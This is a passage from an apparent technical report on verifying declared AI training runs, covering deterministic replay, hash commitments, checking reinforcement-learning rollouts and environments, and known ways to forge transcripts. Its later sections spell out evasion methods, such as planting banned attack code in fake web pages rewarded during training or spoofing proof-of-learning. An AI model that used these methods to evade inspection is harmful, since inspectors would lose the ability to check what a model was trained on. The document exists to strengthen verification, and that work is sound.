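Donaghy and colleagues had to prepare for the replay before the run began. When they added the gradients on one device, the result matched the one from Nvidia's communication library to about one part in 10¹¹, but not in every bit, so they wrote their own collective operations with a fixed order. In a separate test on six machines, combining gradients this way took 2.8 seconds, compared with 0.8 seconds for Nvidia's library.

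For an exact match, the replay also has to reproduce three details of each piece:

- **Shapes.** Merging two workers' micro-batches into a larger one would save time, but the software might then choose a different kernel.
- **Seeds.** Each original worker had its own random state.
- **Expert routing.** In an exact replay, the router makes the same choices again. If the inspector allows a tolerance, a tiny rounding difference could send a token to a different expert and cause a much larger difference, so the inspector would need a record of the original choices. Some models also limit how many tokens an expert accepts from a group, so the replay has to group the tokens as the original run did.

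Pipeline parallelism should cause less trouble, because dividing a model between layers does not split any sums. The inspector mainly needs to know the order in which each stage added up the gradients from its micro-batches.

### Tests with changing numbers of chips

Cloud companies have their own reasons to want identical results from different numbers of chips. If a training job can shrink when other users need chips and grow again at night, fewer chips sit idle. But customers are reluctant to accept this if it changes the model they get.

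*EasyScale* (Li, Xiao et al., 2022) describes a system that solves this for data parallelism. It runs several of the original workers in turn on one GPU. The workers share one copy of the weights, and the system moves each worker's finished gradient to CPU memory while the next worker calculates. In the main test, training started on four Nvidia V100s, moved to two V100s after 100 steps, and moved to one V100 and two older P100s after another 100. The training loss stayed identical to that of a run kept on four V100s.

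The test covered eight models, all small by current standards. It succeeded only when the system saved each worker's random state, its place in the order of communication and how the software had grouped gradients for sending. Without the communication records, the results diverged at the first change in the number of chips. Switching between workers added at most 1% to the running time. Making results match across different types of GPU added less than 1% for four of the models but far more for the other four, which rely on specially optimised kernels.

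Rhyner and colleagues instead remove the rounding that makes the order of addition matter. Their system, CertiSum, trains with 4-bit numbers in blocks that share a scale. The products of these numbers are whole multiples of a small unit, and the chip adds them in a format with room for 24 binary digits. If the total fits, the chip rounds nothing and every order of addition gives the same answer. The total fit for 99.2% of the matrix outputs in one training run. CertiSum tests for this, which takes little computation, and recalculates the doubtful outputs exactly.

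In 200 steps of training on Qwen3-8B, a language model with eight billion weights, Rhyner and colleagues changed the layout every 40 steps:

one GPU → four (data parallel) → two (context parallel) → four (tensor parallel) → two (data parallel)

The loss, saved weights and optimizer states were bit-for-bit identical to those of an uninterrupted run on one GPU. With ordinary rounding, the results diverged at the first change of layout, and the loss later differed by up to 4.2%. CertiSum also gave identical results on AMD and Nvidia chips. It made training steps 12% to 60% slower than ordinary 4-bit training for the larger inputs tested.

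This would let an inspector arrange its chips without imitating the original layout. But the inspected party would have to train with this software and number format from the start. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) offers a less demanding method, in which the chips always add partial results in the same tree-shaped order, however many of them share the work. This method has been demonstrated only for models answering prompts.

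These tests differ greatly from a frontier run. On a cluster with 1% of the original chips, each chip would have to do the work of 100. OPEN-1B's method is meant to let one device replay the work of 48 GPUs, but Rhyner and colleagues point out that its developers report no replay on a different number of devices. None of the tests covered pipeline or expert parallelism, which frontier developers use heavily. The principle does not depend on the number of chips, so the most likely obstacle is a detail of the original layout that nobody recorded.

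### How long a replay takes

Suppose the inspector replays a segment of 100 steps from a run on 100,000 chips, with 10 seconds per step. The work is

100,000 chips × 100 steps × 10 seconds = 10⁸ chip-seconds

Replaying one segment on 1,000 equally fast chips takes 10⁵ seconds, or about 28 hours. Replaying thirty takes about 35 days and covers only 0.35% of the run's 864,000 steps.

| Inspector's chips | One step | One segment of 100 steps | 30 segments |
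|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 347 days |
| 1,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 35 days |
| 10,000 | 100 seconds | 2.8 hours | 3.5 days |

The segments do not depend on each other, so several clusters can divide them up. The inspector would need about 5,000 chips to finish all 30 in a week.

These times assume that the inspector's chips work as efficiently as the originals. How close they come depends partly on memory. Suppose the original cluster held 100 copies of a model with a trillion weights, with each copy spread over 1,000 chips. An inspector with 1,000 chips can keep the same layout within a copy and do the work of the 100 copies one after another. The model and its optimizer state take up 14 terabytes. A thousand chips with 186 gigabytes each, like the Nvidia GB200s that Rhyner and colleagues used, have 186 terabytes in total, so the state can stay in memory and switching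 between copies should add very little time.

A cluster of 50 such chips has only 9.3 terabytes of memory, so it would have to load the model in parts. For each copy it replays, it would read the 16-bit weights twice (4 terabytes) and move the running total of the gradients in and out (8 terabytes). If each chip can transfer 50 gigabytes per second, this takes about 5 seconds, while the calculation for that copy takes 200. The transfers add only 2.4% to the time because the chips do a lot of computation with each part once it is loaded. Intermediate results from the forward pass also need space, and recalculating them instead of storing them would increase the arithmetic by up to about a third. Even without the transfers and recalculation, 50 chips would need 23 days to replay one segment.

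The connections between chips could make the replay faster or slower. A small cluster spends less time exchanging gradients between copies of the model, because it sums most of them locally. In Donaghy and colleagues' tests of ordinary training software, GPUs achieved 40.5% of their peak speed on one machine but only 26.6% on six machines joined by a slow network. However, tensor and expert parallelism exchange data within every layer, so chips would sit idle during the replay if the inspector's links were slower than the original cluster's.

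Changing the layout to suit the smaller cluster can also slow the replay. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) compares ways of dividing a model with 30 billion weights among 64 Nvidia A100s. The best layout used 62% of the chips' peak speed, the worst that ran used 47%, and several others ran out of memory. A slowdown from 62% to 47% would lengthen the 28 hours to about 37 and the 35 days to about 46.

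Hardware failures would interrupt a replay this long. Zheng and colleagues cite a Meta report of about one failure every 2.8 hours on 16,000 GPUs. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 1,000 GPUs would have about 19 failures in 35 days, so the inspector would need to save its own checkpoints.

### Replaying less than a segment

The inspector can save more time by replaying smaller pieces, such as one step, one copy's gradient or a single kernel. In the example, 1,000 chips take 17 minutes to replay a step and 10 seconds to replay one copy's share of it. This works only if the inspected party committed to the result of every piece during training.

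A hash tree makes this practical. The inspected party hashes each result, then repeatedly hashes the hashes together in pairs until only one is left, and hands over only that one. Later, it can prove that a particular result was in the tree by revealing the result and one neighbouring hash at each level, which is about 20 hashes for a million results.

Creating the hashes takes time too. The OPEN-1B run hashed each GPU's batches and its share of the weights, gradients and optimizer state at every step. This took about 6 seconds, a fifth of the step, because the hashing ran on CPUs. In the trillion-weight example, each chip would have to hash about 4 gigabytes of gradients per step. At the speed Arun and colleagues measured on a laptop-class processor, this would add about 0.6 seconds, or 6%, to a 10-second step, unless the chips can hash while doing other work.

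The inspector also has to check that the 100 gradients sum to the committed totals. Otherwise, a cheat could calculate all 100 correctly and add an extra one, from banned data, to the sum. Redoing the whole sum would mean reading 400 terabytes for one step. Instead, the inspector can pick 3,000 weights at random, ask for their values in all 100 gradients, add these in the recorded order and compare the results with the committed totals. This sample would probably expose a falsification of 0.1% of the totals, but not a change to only a few weights. The inspector can also check the optimizer's update for the same weights.

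Whether smaller pieces save computing depends on how the cheat has spread the falsification:

| What is false | Computing for a 95% chance of detection, replaying whole steps | Replaying one copy's gradient at a time |
|---|---|---|
| All the gradients in 10% of steps | 29 steps | 0.29 steps |
| One gradient in 100, in every step | 1 step | 3 steps |

Replaying small pieces takes much less compute to catch a cheat who falsifies entire steps, but somewhat more to catch one who hides a little banned data in every batch. Whatever the size of the pieces, the inspected party must still do all the work of rebuilding the weights for each step drawn.

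The smallest piece anyone has proposed re-running is a single kernel. In a design by Baker and colleagues, network taps record random samples of the data and kernels that enter and leave the chips, and the inspector re-runs some of the kernels on hardware that both sides have secured. This takes very little computing and confirms that the chips carry out instructions as described. The inspector would still have to show that thousands of recorded kernels make up the declared training program, which Baker and colleagues call an unsolved problem. Taps on individual chips would also have to handle about a terabyte per second, and installing them would require changing some of the most advanced parts of the hardware.

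### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

Refereed delegation lets a third party find out, with very little computing, who is wrong when two parties run the same computation and get different results. Verde applies this to two firms running the same training job for a customer. It finds the training step on which they disagree, then narrows the dispute to a single operation within that step.

To do this, each firm lists the step's operations in a fixed order, with hashes of every operation's inputs and outputs. The referee looks for the first entry where the lists differ. There are three possibilities:

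- The firms disagree about which operation comes next. The referee checks the customer's program.
- They disagree about an input. The referee asks for proof from the hash tree that the input came from the starting checkpoint or an earlier operation.
- They agree on the inputs but not the output. The referee recalculates that operation.

Only the third case requires much computing. Arun and colleagues estimate that it takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. A large matrix multiplication can be split further into pieces that need only dozens of megabytes of memory. Cryptographic proofs would remove the need for a second firm, but they take at least 10,000 times as much computing as the job itself.

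This works only if honest firms get identical results, so Verde uses RepOps, the library of repeatable operations that Gensyn later used for OPEN-1B. RepOps made training a language model with a billion weights 67% slower on an A100 and 374% slower on a T4, an older and smaller GPU. Fine-tuning a model with eight billion weights took a little over twice as long as usual. These tests used 32-bit numbers and one GPU at a time. OPEN-1B's slowdown was larger, probably in part because it was measured against faster 16-bit software.

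Several of Verde's assumptions would not hold under a treaty. The method guarantees a correct result only if at least one of the firms is honest and has run the whole job. Only the inspected party would have run the whole job, and a second full run would require another cluster of similar size. The referee also has to know the model's structure, starting weights and training data, which a state would not want to show a rival. Both sides also have to accept the referee's verdict.

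Verde's method becomes more useful once a sampled replay has failed. By then, the inspected party and the inspector's cluster have both run the same 100 steps and got different results. The two sides can compare hashes to find the first step that differs, then the first operation within it that differs, and each can recalculate that operation on a processor it trusts. Srivastava and colleagues suggest a similar search for disputes between a trainer and an auditor, and note that it can also expose a corrupt auditor.

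For a frontier run, the list of operations would have to include every exchange between chips. Verde's 2025 version did not cover these exchanges. OPEN-1B added them for data parallelism, but someone still has to add them for tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism.

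## Replaying reinforcement learning and agent training

Ordinary training uses a dataset that exists before the run begins. In reinforcement learning, the model produces much of the data itself by attempting tasks, and a program or a person scores each attempt, or rollout. When the model is an agent, a rollout alternates between the model's actions, such as commands, and outside responses, such as a program's output or a web page. The inspector therefore has to check both where the rollouts came from and how they were used in training.

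Reinforcement learning can take up a large part of a model's training compute, though developers don't always publish enough to calculate the share. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a company blog post by Digital Applied, reports that the coding-tool maker Cursor disclosed using more compute for reinforcement learning on its Composer 1.5 model than for pre-training the base model. Reinforcement learning's share of chip time can be even higher. The research organisation Epoch AI assumes that chips run at 5–20% of peak speed in reinforcement learning and 15–35% in pre-training, so at the midpoints the same number of operations takes twice as long in reinforcement learning. One of the eight treaty proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* would set a separate cap on post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, of 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of its cap on total training.

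### Why the data cannot be committed to in advance

An early commitment requires the inspected party to fix its data before the run produces any weights. In reinforcement learning, the data for step 500 depends on weights that do not exist until shortly before that step, so nobody can fix or shuffle the data in advance. Baker and colleagues point out that this rules out random data order, one of the defences against false transcripts.

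The inspected party can still commit to everything that produces the data: the starting weights, code, tasks, scoring programs and random seeds. If rerunning them always gives the same rollouts, committing to them also fixes the data. But if a rollout depends on even one response that nobody can reproduce, such as a live web page, the commitment no longer fixes the data.

The party could then hash each batch of rollouts and send the inspector the hash before training on the batch. Baker and colleagues also suggest making a model's outputs depend on a value supplied by the inspector, for example through the sampling seed, to prove that the party produced the outputs after receiving the value. If the inspector sent a new value for every step, a forger would have to invent each batch in the time between receiving the value and sending the hash.

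### Separate programs and old weights

Developers often use one program, the sampler, to generate rollouts and another, the trainer, to update the weights. In asynchronous training, the two run at the same time on different chips, so the trainer does not have to wait for the sampler. The rollouts then come from slightly outdated weights.

In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) describe an extreme case in which their company, Prime Intellect, trained a model with 32 billion weights using rollouts from volunteers' computers around the world, while a central cluster updated the weights. Sending out each new version of the weights took 14 minutes on average, so the rollouts came from weights at least two steps old. In a smaller trial, a delay of up to four steps did not slow learning.

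An inspector therefore needs to know which weights produced each rollout, and sometimes each part of a rollout. *RollVerify* (2026) describes pausing long rollouts and resuming them after an update, so one answer can contain text from several model versions. The sampler may also use a compressed copy of the weights. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes experiments with 8-bit weights and with a sampler that receives new weights only every 64 steps. A training transcript would have to record the version and number format of the weights.

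### A coding agent in a sandbox

Suppose a company declares 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning for a coding agent with a trillion weights. At each step, the agent makes 16 attempts at each of 256 programming tasks, the same numbers as in INTELLECT-2. These 4,096 attempts, called rollouts, average 20,000 tokens each. Each rollout takes place in a container, an isolated set of files and programs with no internet access, where the agent reads files, edits code and runs commands. The agent then receives a reward of 1 if its code passes all the hidden tests and 0 otherwise.

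The inspector can divide the check into four parts:

1. Repeat the weight update from the recorded rollouts and rewards.
2. Repeat the generation of some rollouts from the declared weights and seeds.
3. Repeat the environment's responses by running the recorded commands in a fresh container.
4. Repeat the scoring.

### Repeating the weight update

A common type of update compares each rollout's reward r with the average reward r̄ for attempts at the same task:

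gradient = average of (r − r̄) × gradient of the rollout's log-probability

If 4 of 16 attempts pass, r̄ is 0.25. Each passing attempt then has a weight of +0.75 and each failing one −0.25, so the update makes the model more likely to write answers like those that passed.

To repeat a training update, the inspector needs the rollouts, the rewards and the order in which the trainer processed them. Some methods also correct for the difference between the sampler and the trainer, and for these the log must include the probabilities the sampler assigned to its tokens. The check takes as much computation as the original update. It shows that the recorded rollouts and rewards lead from one checkpoint to the next, but not what generated the rollouts or whether the rewards were correct.

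Rounding differences can be more damaging here than in ordinary training. Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, replayed a run of the language model Qwen3-1.7B from its saved rollouts. The replayed model improved at first, but by step 100 its accuracy on a maths test had fallen to nearly zero. With perfectly repeatable updates, the replay would have reproduced the original model.

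Subtracting r̄ helps explain the collapse. On average, the subtraction has no effect as long as the model being trained is the one that wrote the rollouts. Once the two differ, it pushes the replayed model further from the original, so small differences compound. A standard correction delayed the sharp drop until after about step 600.

Starting each segment from a declared checkpoint limits the drift, but a segment of 100 steps may still be too long if the inspector allows a tolerance. Shorter segments are affordable because the example run has only 1,000 steps. The inspector could replay single steps if a full checkpoint were stored after every step. This would take 14 petabytes, or about €250,000 worth of disks at the price Cankaya and colleagues assumed for network traffic.

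### Repeating the generation

At each position, a language model calculates a probability for every token that could come next, and the sampler uses a random number to choose one. A tiny rounding difference changes the choice only if the random number falls very close to the boundary between two tokens. But once one token differs, the rest of the rollout may be completely different.

Thinking Machines gave a model with 235 billion weights the same prompt 1,000 times, always taking the most likely token, and got 80 different answers. The answers differed because the server processed varying numbers of requests together, which changed the rounding. With batch-invariant software, all 1,000 answers were identical. To repeat a rollout exactly, the inspector therefore needs the weights, the seeds, and either batch-invariant software or a record of how the sampler grouped its requests.

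The sampler and trainer may also compute different probabilities for the same token. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that they load the same weights but round differently, and that the mismatch is worse in mixture-of-experts models. In one example from *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026), the sampler continued "The problem states" with "that", while the trainer gave a higher probability to a colon and a line break than to "that".

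The inspector can replay the generator and the trainer exactly even if they compute different probabilities for the same tokens, but the check would be much faster if the probabilities matched. Generation is slow because the model has to produce one token at a time. If the trainer computes exactly the same probabilities when it reads a finished rollout, the inspector can process the whole text in one pass and confirm that each recorded token follows from the probabilities and random number at its position.

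Developers also want the sampler and trainer to agree, because a mismatch can make training collapse. In 2025, Thinking Machines made the two match bit for bit for an eight-billion-weight model. Training then went smoothly, whereas an uncorrected run with mismatched programs collapsed. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* reports the same kind of match for a 30-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model on 64 H100s. With an ordinary sampler, the average training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280. With the matched sampler, it rose to 0.753. These experiments covered only maths problems. Matching the arithmetic also does not remove the delay in asynchronous training, so the inspector still has to load the older version of the weights that the sampler used.

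### Checking rollouts from untrusted machines

Prime Intellect could not demand exact matches because its volunteers used many kinds of GPU. It relied on a more tolerant check, described by Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*:

1. At every 32nd token, the volunteer's computer takes the model's final hidden state, the list of numbers from which the model calculates the next token's probabilities.
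2. It finds the 128 largest values, which rounding affects least, and packs them into a proof of 258 bytes.
3. A trusted computer runs the declared model over the finished text in one pass and compares its own values with those in the proof.

This can be up to 100 times faster than generating the text. Ong and colleagues tested it with several language models, two types of GPU and different attention software. With the declared model and prompt, at most 28 of the 128 values differed in their binary exponent, which sets a number's rough size. This was within the limit of 38. With a secretly altered prompt, at least 67 differed.

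In INTELLECT-2, making the proofs slowed generation by about 1%, and checking a sample of the submitted rollouts usually took less than a minute. If a file failed the check, the system expelled the computer that sent it.

The proof shows that the declared model processed the text, but not that the model wrote it. A cheat could have another model write the rollout and then run the declared model over it to make the proof. Jaghouar and colleagues therefore added a statistical test for text containing too many tokens to which the declared model assigns low probability. Ong and colleagues warn that slight changes to the weights are hard to detect. Neighbouring versions of the model in a reinforcement learning run may differ very little, so a rollout from the wrong version might pass. An exact check would catch both kinds of cheating.

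An inspected party that can choose its random seeds can cheat even if the check is exact. It could generate 1,000 attempts at a task and declare only the 16 that suit it best. INTELLECT-2 assigned tasks with a fixed formula, based on the volunteer's address, the step and the number of earlier submissions, so that volunteers could not pick easy ones. An inspector would need a similar rule to set the random numbers used to sample each token.

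The log also has to include discarded rollouts. INTELLECT-2 dropped tasks on which all 16 attempts earned the same reward, because r − r̄ is then zero. It then generated more rollouts until the batch was full. An inspector who saw only the remaining rollouts could not tell whether the developer had removed others for an undeclared reason.

Jaghouar and colleagues used about 4.5 times as much computing to generate rollouts as to update the weights. An inspector who repeated only the updates of such a run would cover about 18% of its computing. Sampling makes it practical to check the rest. As with segments, checking 299 rollouts chosen at random gives a 95% chance of catching a falsified one if 1% are falsified. For the coding agent, 299 rollouts contain about six million tokens, or 7% of the tokens in a single step, but they would come from about 260 different versions of the model. With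 16-bit weights, each version is two terabytes, so loading them all over a 100-gigabit link would take about 12 hours.

### Repeating the environment

For the coding agent, the log must include every command, every response and a hash of each container image (the saved files and programs from which a container starts). The inspector starts a fresh container, enters the recorded commands in order and compares the outputs with the recorded responses. This needs ordinary processors rather than AI chips. Matching outputs show that the responses came from the declared container, but the inspector still has to examine what the container holds.

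Ordinary programs can also produce different output each time they run. They may print the time, list files in a different order, or fail a test because a slower machine hit the time limit. The developer can set fixed values for the clock, random seeds and processor limits in advance. The inspector can also ignore harmless differences such as timestamps, but a dishonest developer could hide information in any field the inspector ignores.

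Software for replaying agents is still at an early stage. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a system that records an agent's run and signs the record. In ten test scenarios, it replayed all the model's responses without calling a live model. But only two of ten workloads that used tools ran to the end, because the system did not yet substitute recorded tool responses. This gap in the software looks fixable.

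The number of environments could be a larger burden. Barber and Denain, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, cite a 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on reinforcement learning environments in a year. A developer that buys environments from many suppliers would need the right to keep every version and run it in front of an inspector.

### Repeating the scoring

Finally, the inspector runs the hidden tests on the files the agent left and compares the result with the recorded reward. The log must include the tests, the files and any settings that affect the outcome. Running the tests should take little computing for most programming tasks.

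Repeating the scoring matters because the rewards determine what the model learns. If a cheat swapped the rewards for success and failure, the same rollouts would teach the agent to fail. In INTELLECT-2, the volunteers' own computers ran the tests on the model's code and reported the rewards. The only checks on these rewards that Jaghouar and colleagues describe confirm that the values are within set bounds, so a volunteer could have reported a failed attempt as a success.

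If another model scores the agent's work, the inspector can re-run that model in the same way as the agent, given its weights, prompt and seed. If people do the scoring, the inspector has only their recorded ratings. It could ask others to rate a sample, but it would be hard to tell an honest disagreement from a false rating. Repeating the scoring also does not show that the tests measure what the developer claims, so someone has to read the tests.

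For the example run, the records might take up the following space:

| Record | Assumption | Size for 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 4 bytes per token | 0.33 terabytes |
| TOPLOC proofs | 258 bytes per 32 tokens | 0.66 terabytes |
| Container images | 10,000 images of 2 gigabytes | 20 terabytes |
| Expert choices | 8 experts in each of 60 layers, 1 byte each | 39 terabytes |
| Checkpoints | One per step, 14 terabytes each | 14,000 terabytes |

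The expert choices matter only when the inspector replays a mixture-of-experts model with a tolerance. Checkpoints take up nearly all the storage space, so trimming the other logs would save little.

### An agent that browses the live web

If the company trains the agent to answer research questions by searching the web, the inspector can still repeat the weight updates. It can also repeat the generation using the recorded pages, and the scoring if each question has a declared answer.

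An inspector who replays an agent's web browsing may not get the same pages, because news sites change and search engines reorder their results. If the agent sent a message or made a booking, replaying that step would send a second message or make a second booking. If the agent consulted a person, that person may answer differently the second time, and if it consulted another company's model that has since been withdrawn, the inspector cannot query it at all.

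The inspector can use the recorded response instead of a live one. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (Alimoğlu, 2026) proposes this for chains of models and tools, and notes that it only tests whether later steps are consistent with the record. It does not show that the outside event happened.

The inspector also can't solve the problem by fetching a page again and accepting anything with a similar meaning. Alimoğlu tested this kind of check on a language model's answers to quiz questions. With a fixed threshold, the check accepted 27 of 29 fabricated answers, and re-running the model more times did not help.

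### Recorded responses as a source of undeclared data

If a rule bans training on working cyberattack code, a developer could evade it by writing a fake web page that contains such code and setting a task that rewards the agent for reproducing it. Training software usually leaves the page's text out of the loss, so the model does not learn from it directly. But when the agent copies the code into its answer, it earns a reward, and training makes those tokens more likely. If the inspector accepts the page as a recorded response, the update, generation and scoring all replay perfectly.

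The fake page could also contain answers from a stronger, undeclared model, and a small amount of text might be enough. Sheng and colleagues trained the original Qwen3-1.7B repeatedly on the last of 1,000 batches from its reinforcement learning run. That batch held 4,096 rollouts, which would come to about 330 megabytes of text even at 20,000 tokens each. The original model scored 71.9 percentage points below the fully trained one on a set of logic puzzles, and training on this single batch reduced the gap to 0.9 points.

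Cheating through web pages would probably take more text than Sheng and colleagues used, because they trained the model directly on rollouts generated by a further-trained version of the same model. A smaller model needed the last 50 batches to recover most of its gains. Still, the result suggests an inspector cannot dismiss outside responses just because they make up a small part of the data. A developer could also use this method to hide reinforcement learning itself, by running it on undeclared chips and then presenting training on the resulting answers as ordinary fine-tuning.

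Researchers have suggested several ways to check where such text came from, and each leaves a gap:

- **Signed logs.** A signature shows that nobody has altered a record since the signing. Seyedkazemi Ardebili found that NovaFabric detected all three kinds of tampering tested, but warns that whoever holds the key can sign a false record. The signature would have to come from the website or another outside party. Ordinary web encryption does not provide one, because both ends of the connection share the keys and either could forge the record later.
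- **Network taps.** A tap on the data centre's outward link can show that a response arrived at the declared time, if the inspected party reveals the keys needed to decrypt it. It cannot show that the website was genuine, since the party could have set up the site itself.
- **Tracing the source.** Baker and colleagues suggest asking the inspected party to show where a random sample of its data came from, for instance by pointing to its place in a public dataset or naming the third party that supplied it. But someone could plant material in a public source or put pressure on a supplier. Requiring the public datasets to be old would make planting impractically slow, at some cost to the model's performance.
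- **Examining the text.** Baker and colleagues also propose statistical tests and a trusted AI model that looks for suspicious content. This might catch plain attack code, but a cheat could disguise it.

A tap and an outside signature together would be much harder to fool than either alone, but few websites are likely to sign every page for an AI inspector. For most training, a simpler solution is to let the agent browse a copy of part of the web that an independent archive saved before the run. The developer can commit to the copy in advance, and the inspector can repeat every search and page view as it would in the coding agent's container. The agent would miss recent events and could not practise on live services, so developers would probably still want some live browsing. The inspector could limit how much text enters through live browsing and examine all of it instead of a sample.

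## False transcripts that pass replay

Every segment of a declared run can replay perfectly even though the declaration is false. Suppose a company trains a model for 90 days on text that includes banned cyberattack code. It then trains the same model for ten more days on harmless text and declares only those ten days, giving the weights from day 90 as the starting weights. An inspector who replays the whole declared run will get results that match bit for bit, because the company did run it. But the replay doesn't cover the first 90 days, when the model learned about cyberattacks.

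Choi and colleagues separate two properties of a transcript. Faithfulness means running the declared procedure produces the declared result, which replay tests. Uniqueness means nobody could feasibly have made a false declaration that passes the checks. Verifying a treaty requires both, because an inspector who confirms that harmless data could produce a model still doesn't know whether the developer trained it on that data.

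A single training step shows why a faithful transcript may not be unique. The update depends on the average gradient over the batch. For a model with one weight, a batch with gradients 3 and 5 gives the same update as a batch with gradients 2 and 6, because both average 4. A verifier cannot tell from the weights alone which batch the developer used. In a real model the averages would have to agree for every weight, which is much harder to arrange, but nobody has proved that it is infeasible.

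Uniqueness matters less when a customer outsources training. In both *OVIG* and the scheme by Arun and colleagues, the customer fixes the starting weights, data and training program, so the contractor cannot choose a convenient false procedure. Under a treaty, the inspected party could choose one because it writes the declaration itself.

### How forgers beat proof-of-learning

Proof-of-learning failed within a year even at its original task of stopping a thief. In *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) built spoofs (false transcripts designed to pass inspection) from invented checkpoints and training images with changes too small to see.

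The tests used small image classifiers trained on two standard datasets of 50,000 tiny images each and on ten classes from a larger dataset. The spoofs passed the distance test and took less time and storage than honest training. Spoofing was still faster when the forger used an Nvidia T4 and the honest trainer used a much faster V100. It also worked when the forger's images did not overlap with the honest trainer's, so an inspector could not find the false dataset by looking for altered copies of the original images.

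Fang and colleagues found that these spoofs depended on lenient settings. The inspector compared weights only every 100 steps and, for one collection, accepted a difference of 10% of the distance between independently trained models. When the researchers cut both numbers by a factor of ten, the spoofs stopped working.

Fang and colleagues then built spoofs that worked without lenient settings and needed almost no computation. One exploited the fixed tolerance and passed even when the inspector replayed every segment. Another exploited the rule that the inspector replays the segments with the largest weight changes. They could block all the known spoofs by scaling the tolerance to the size of each weight change, but they could not prove that this would block others. Requiring a bitwise match would remove the tolerance entirely.

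More encouragingly, Fang and colleagues could not construct a genuine training history that ended at a stolen model's weights, either by reordering the training images or by creating new ones. In one experiment, they tried every image in the training set, and none moved a newly initialised model closer to the stolen one.

This is weak evidence about a developer that has broken a rule, because such a developer has already done a real training run that produced the final weights.

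Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody can currently prove that proof-of-learning is secure. A proof would have to show that finding a valid path to a model's final weights does not take less computation when those weights are already known, which is an open problem in the theory of optimisation. Some simple models clearly fail this condition, such as a linear model with a single best solution that training reaches from any starting point. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed proof-of-learning that withstands deliberate attacks as an unsolved problem.

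### Fixing the starting weights and the data order

Many spoofs depend on the forger choosing convenient starting weights, or data that pushes the weights in a chosen direction. Choi and colleagues remove both choices by deriving the run's seed from its dataset:

1. The developer hashes every document in the dataset.
2. It hashes the list of hashes together with a short number of its own choice, and the result is the seed. The number lets an honest developer repeat an experiment with a different seed.
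3. Public random-number generators turn the seed into the starting weights and the order of the documents.

Changing one letter of one document changes the seed, and therefore the starting weights and the order of the documents. If a developer removes the banned files from its declared dataset, the new order will not match the checkpoints from the real run. The developer could keep making small changes to the dataset to look for an order that matches, but even 20 documents have 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders.

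The rule also makes it hard to create documents that produce a chosen gradient. A document's gradient depends on the weights at that point in training, and the forger has to write the document before knowing those weights. Someone might find data that pushes almost any weights in the same direction, though Choi and colleagues know of no way to do this. Baker and colleagues suggest checking whether the gradients in a run are suspiciously similar to one another.

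Requiring an exact match makes forgery harder still. Fang and colleagues note that an image in their tests has 3,072 numbers, while the smaller of their two models has 270,000 weights, so a forger altering an image can adjust far fewer values than must be matched. The OPEN-1B run has a similar imbalance, with 4.7 million tokens in a batch and 1.61 billion weights in the model. This doesn't rule out a false batch that leads to exactly the right weights, but it suggests one would be very hard to find.

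Choi and colleagues argue informally that a forger could not find a seed whose starting weights happen to lead to the model it wants to disguise. The units in a layer of a neural network can swap places, along with their connections, without changing the network's outputs. A layer of only ten units has 3.6 million equivalent arrangements, each with different weights. Training from random starting weights is equally likely to end at any of them, so it will almost never end near the one the forger needs. The argument assumes that the arrangements lie far apart, which they did not prove.

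Fixing the start and the order also restricts honest developers:

- A developer that fine-tunes an existing model does not start from random weights. The inspector would need the earlier model's transcript too, and the publisher of a downloaded model may not have kept one.
- Some developers deliberately train on different kinds of data at different stages. Choi and colleagues allow a new seed for each stage, as long as each has too many documents for anyone to search through the possible orders.
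- The rule cannot fix the order of data that a model generates during reinforcement learning.

### Joined runs, and data added or left out

A forger can also present parts of two separate runs as one, or add or leave out data in a few segments. Random replays will probably miss such changes, so the inspector also needs tests it can run on every segment.

Choi and colleagues' main test of this kind uses a model's temporary memory of recent data, which they measure as

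memorisation of a passage = average loss on unseen text − loss on that passage

This number jumps when the model trains on the passage and then slowly falls, so the inspector can use it to check the data order. If the declared order is false, a sampled passage has an even chance of showing an above-median jump in the segment where it supposedly appeared. If 70 out of 100 passages show one, the declared order fits much better than chance. A result that high would occur by chance only about once in 25,000 trials.

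To look for missing data, the inspector compares the declared passages with unseen text. Suppose the developer skipped 20% of the passages in a segment. The skipped passages behave like unseen text, so about 10% of them, or 2% of all the declared passages, have jumps below the 10th percentile for unseen text. If the inspector finds that only 0.5% of the declared passages have jumps that small, the developer can have skipped at most about 5%.

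Choi and colleagues tested these ideas in 2023 on GPT-2, with 124 million weights. They trained it for 18,000 steps on 8.8 billion tokens of web text and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps.

| What was false | How they produced it | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs presented as one | Switched to another run after the ninth checkpoint | A jump in the weights, and no memory of data from before the join |
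| Invented checkpoints | Blended two real checkpoints to fill the gap between them | No memory of the declared data, although the loss looked normal |
| Undeclared data | Added 50% more web text, or 5% computer code, to one segment | An unusually large weight change, and then a failed replay |
| Missing data | Left out 5%, 50% or 95% of the data | Too many passages with no sign of memorisation |

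For most of these tests, the inspector needed only 1% of the training data. Choi and colleagues also examined three published Pythia models, with 70 million, 410 million and one billion weights. The memorisation effect was clearer in the larger models, and for the largest, a sample of 0.1% was enough. The test for missing data did not work well on the smallest model. On the largest, it could rule out omissions of more than about 5%, even with 5,000 steps between checkpoints.

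Memorisation tests cannot reveal undeclared data because the inspector does not know which passages to test. In the GPT-2 experiment, the 5% of added code was about 25 million tokens in one segment, but a collection of working cyberattacks could be far smaller. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest amount of data hidden in a few segments would escape their tests.

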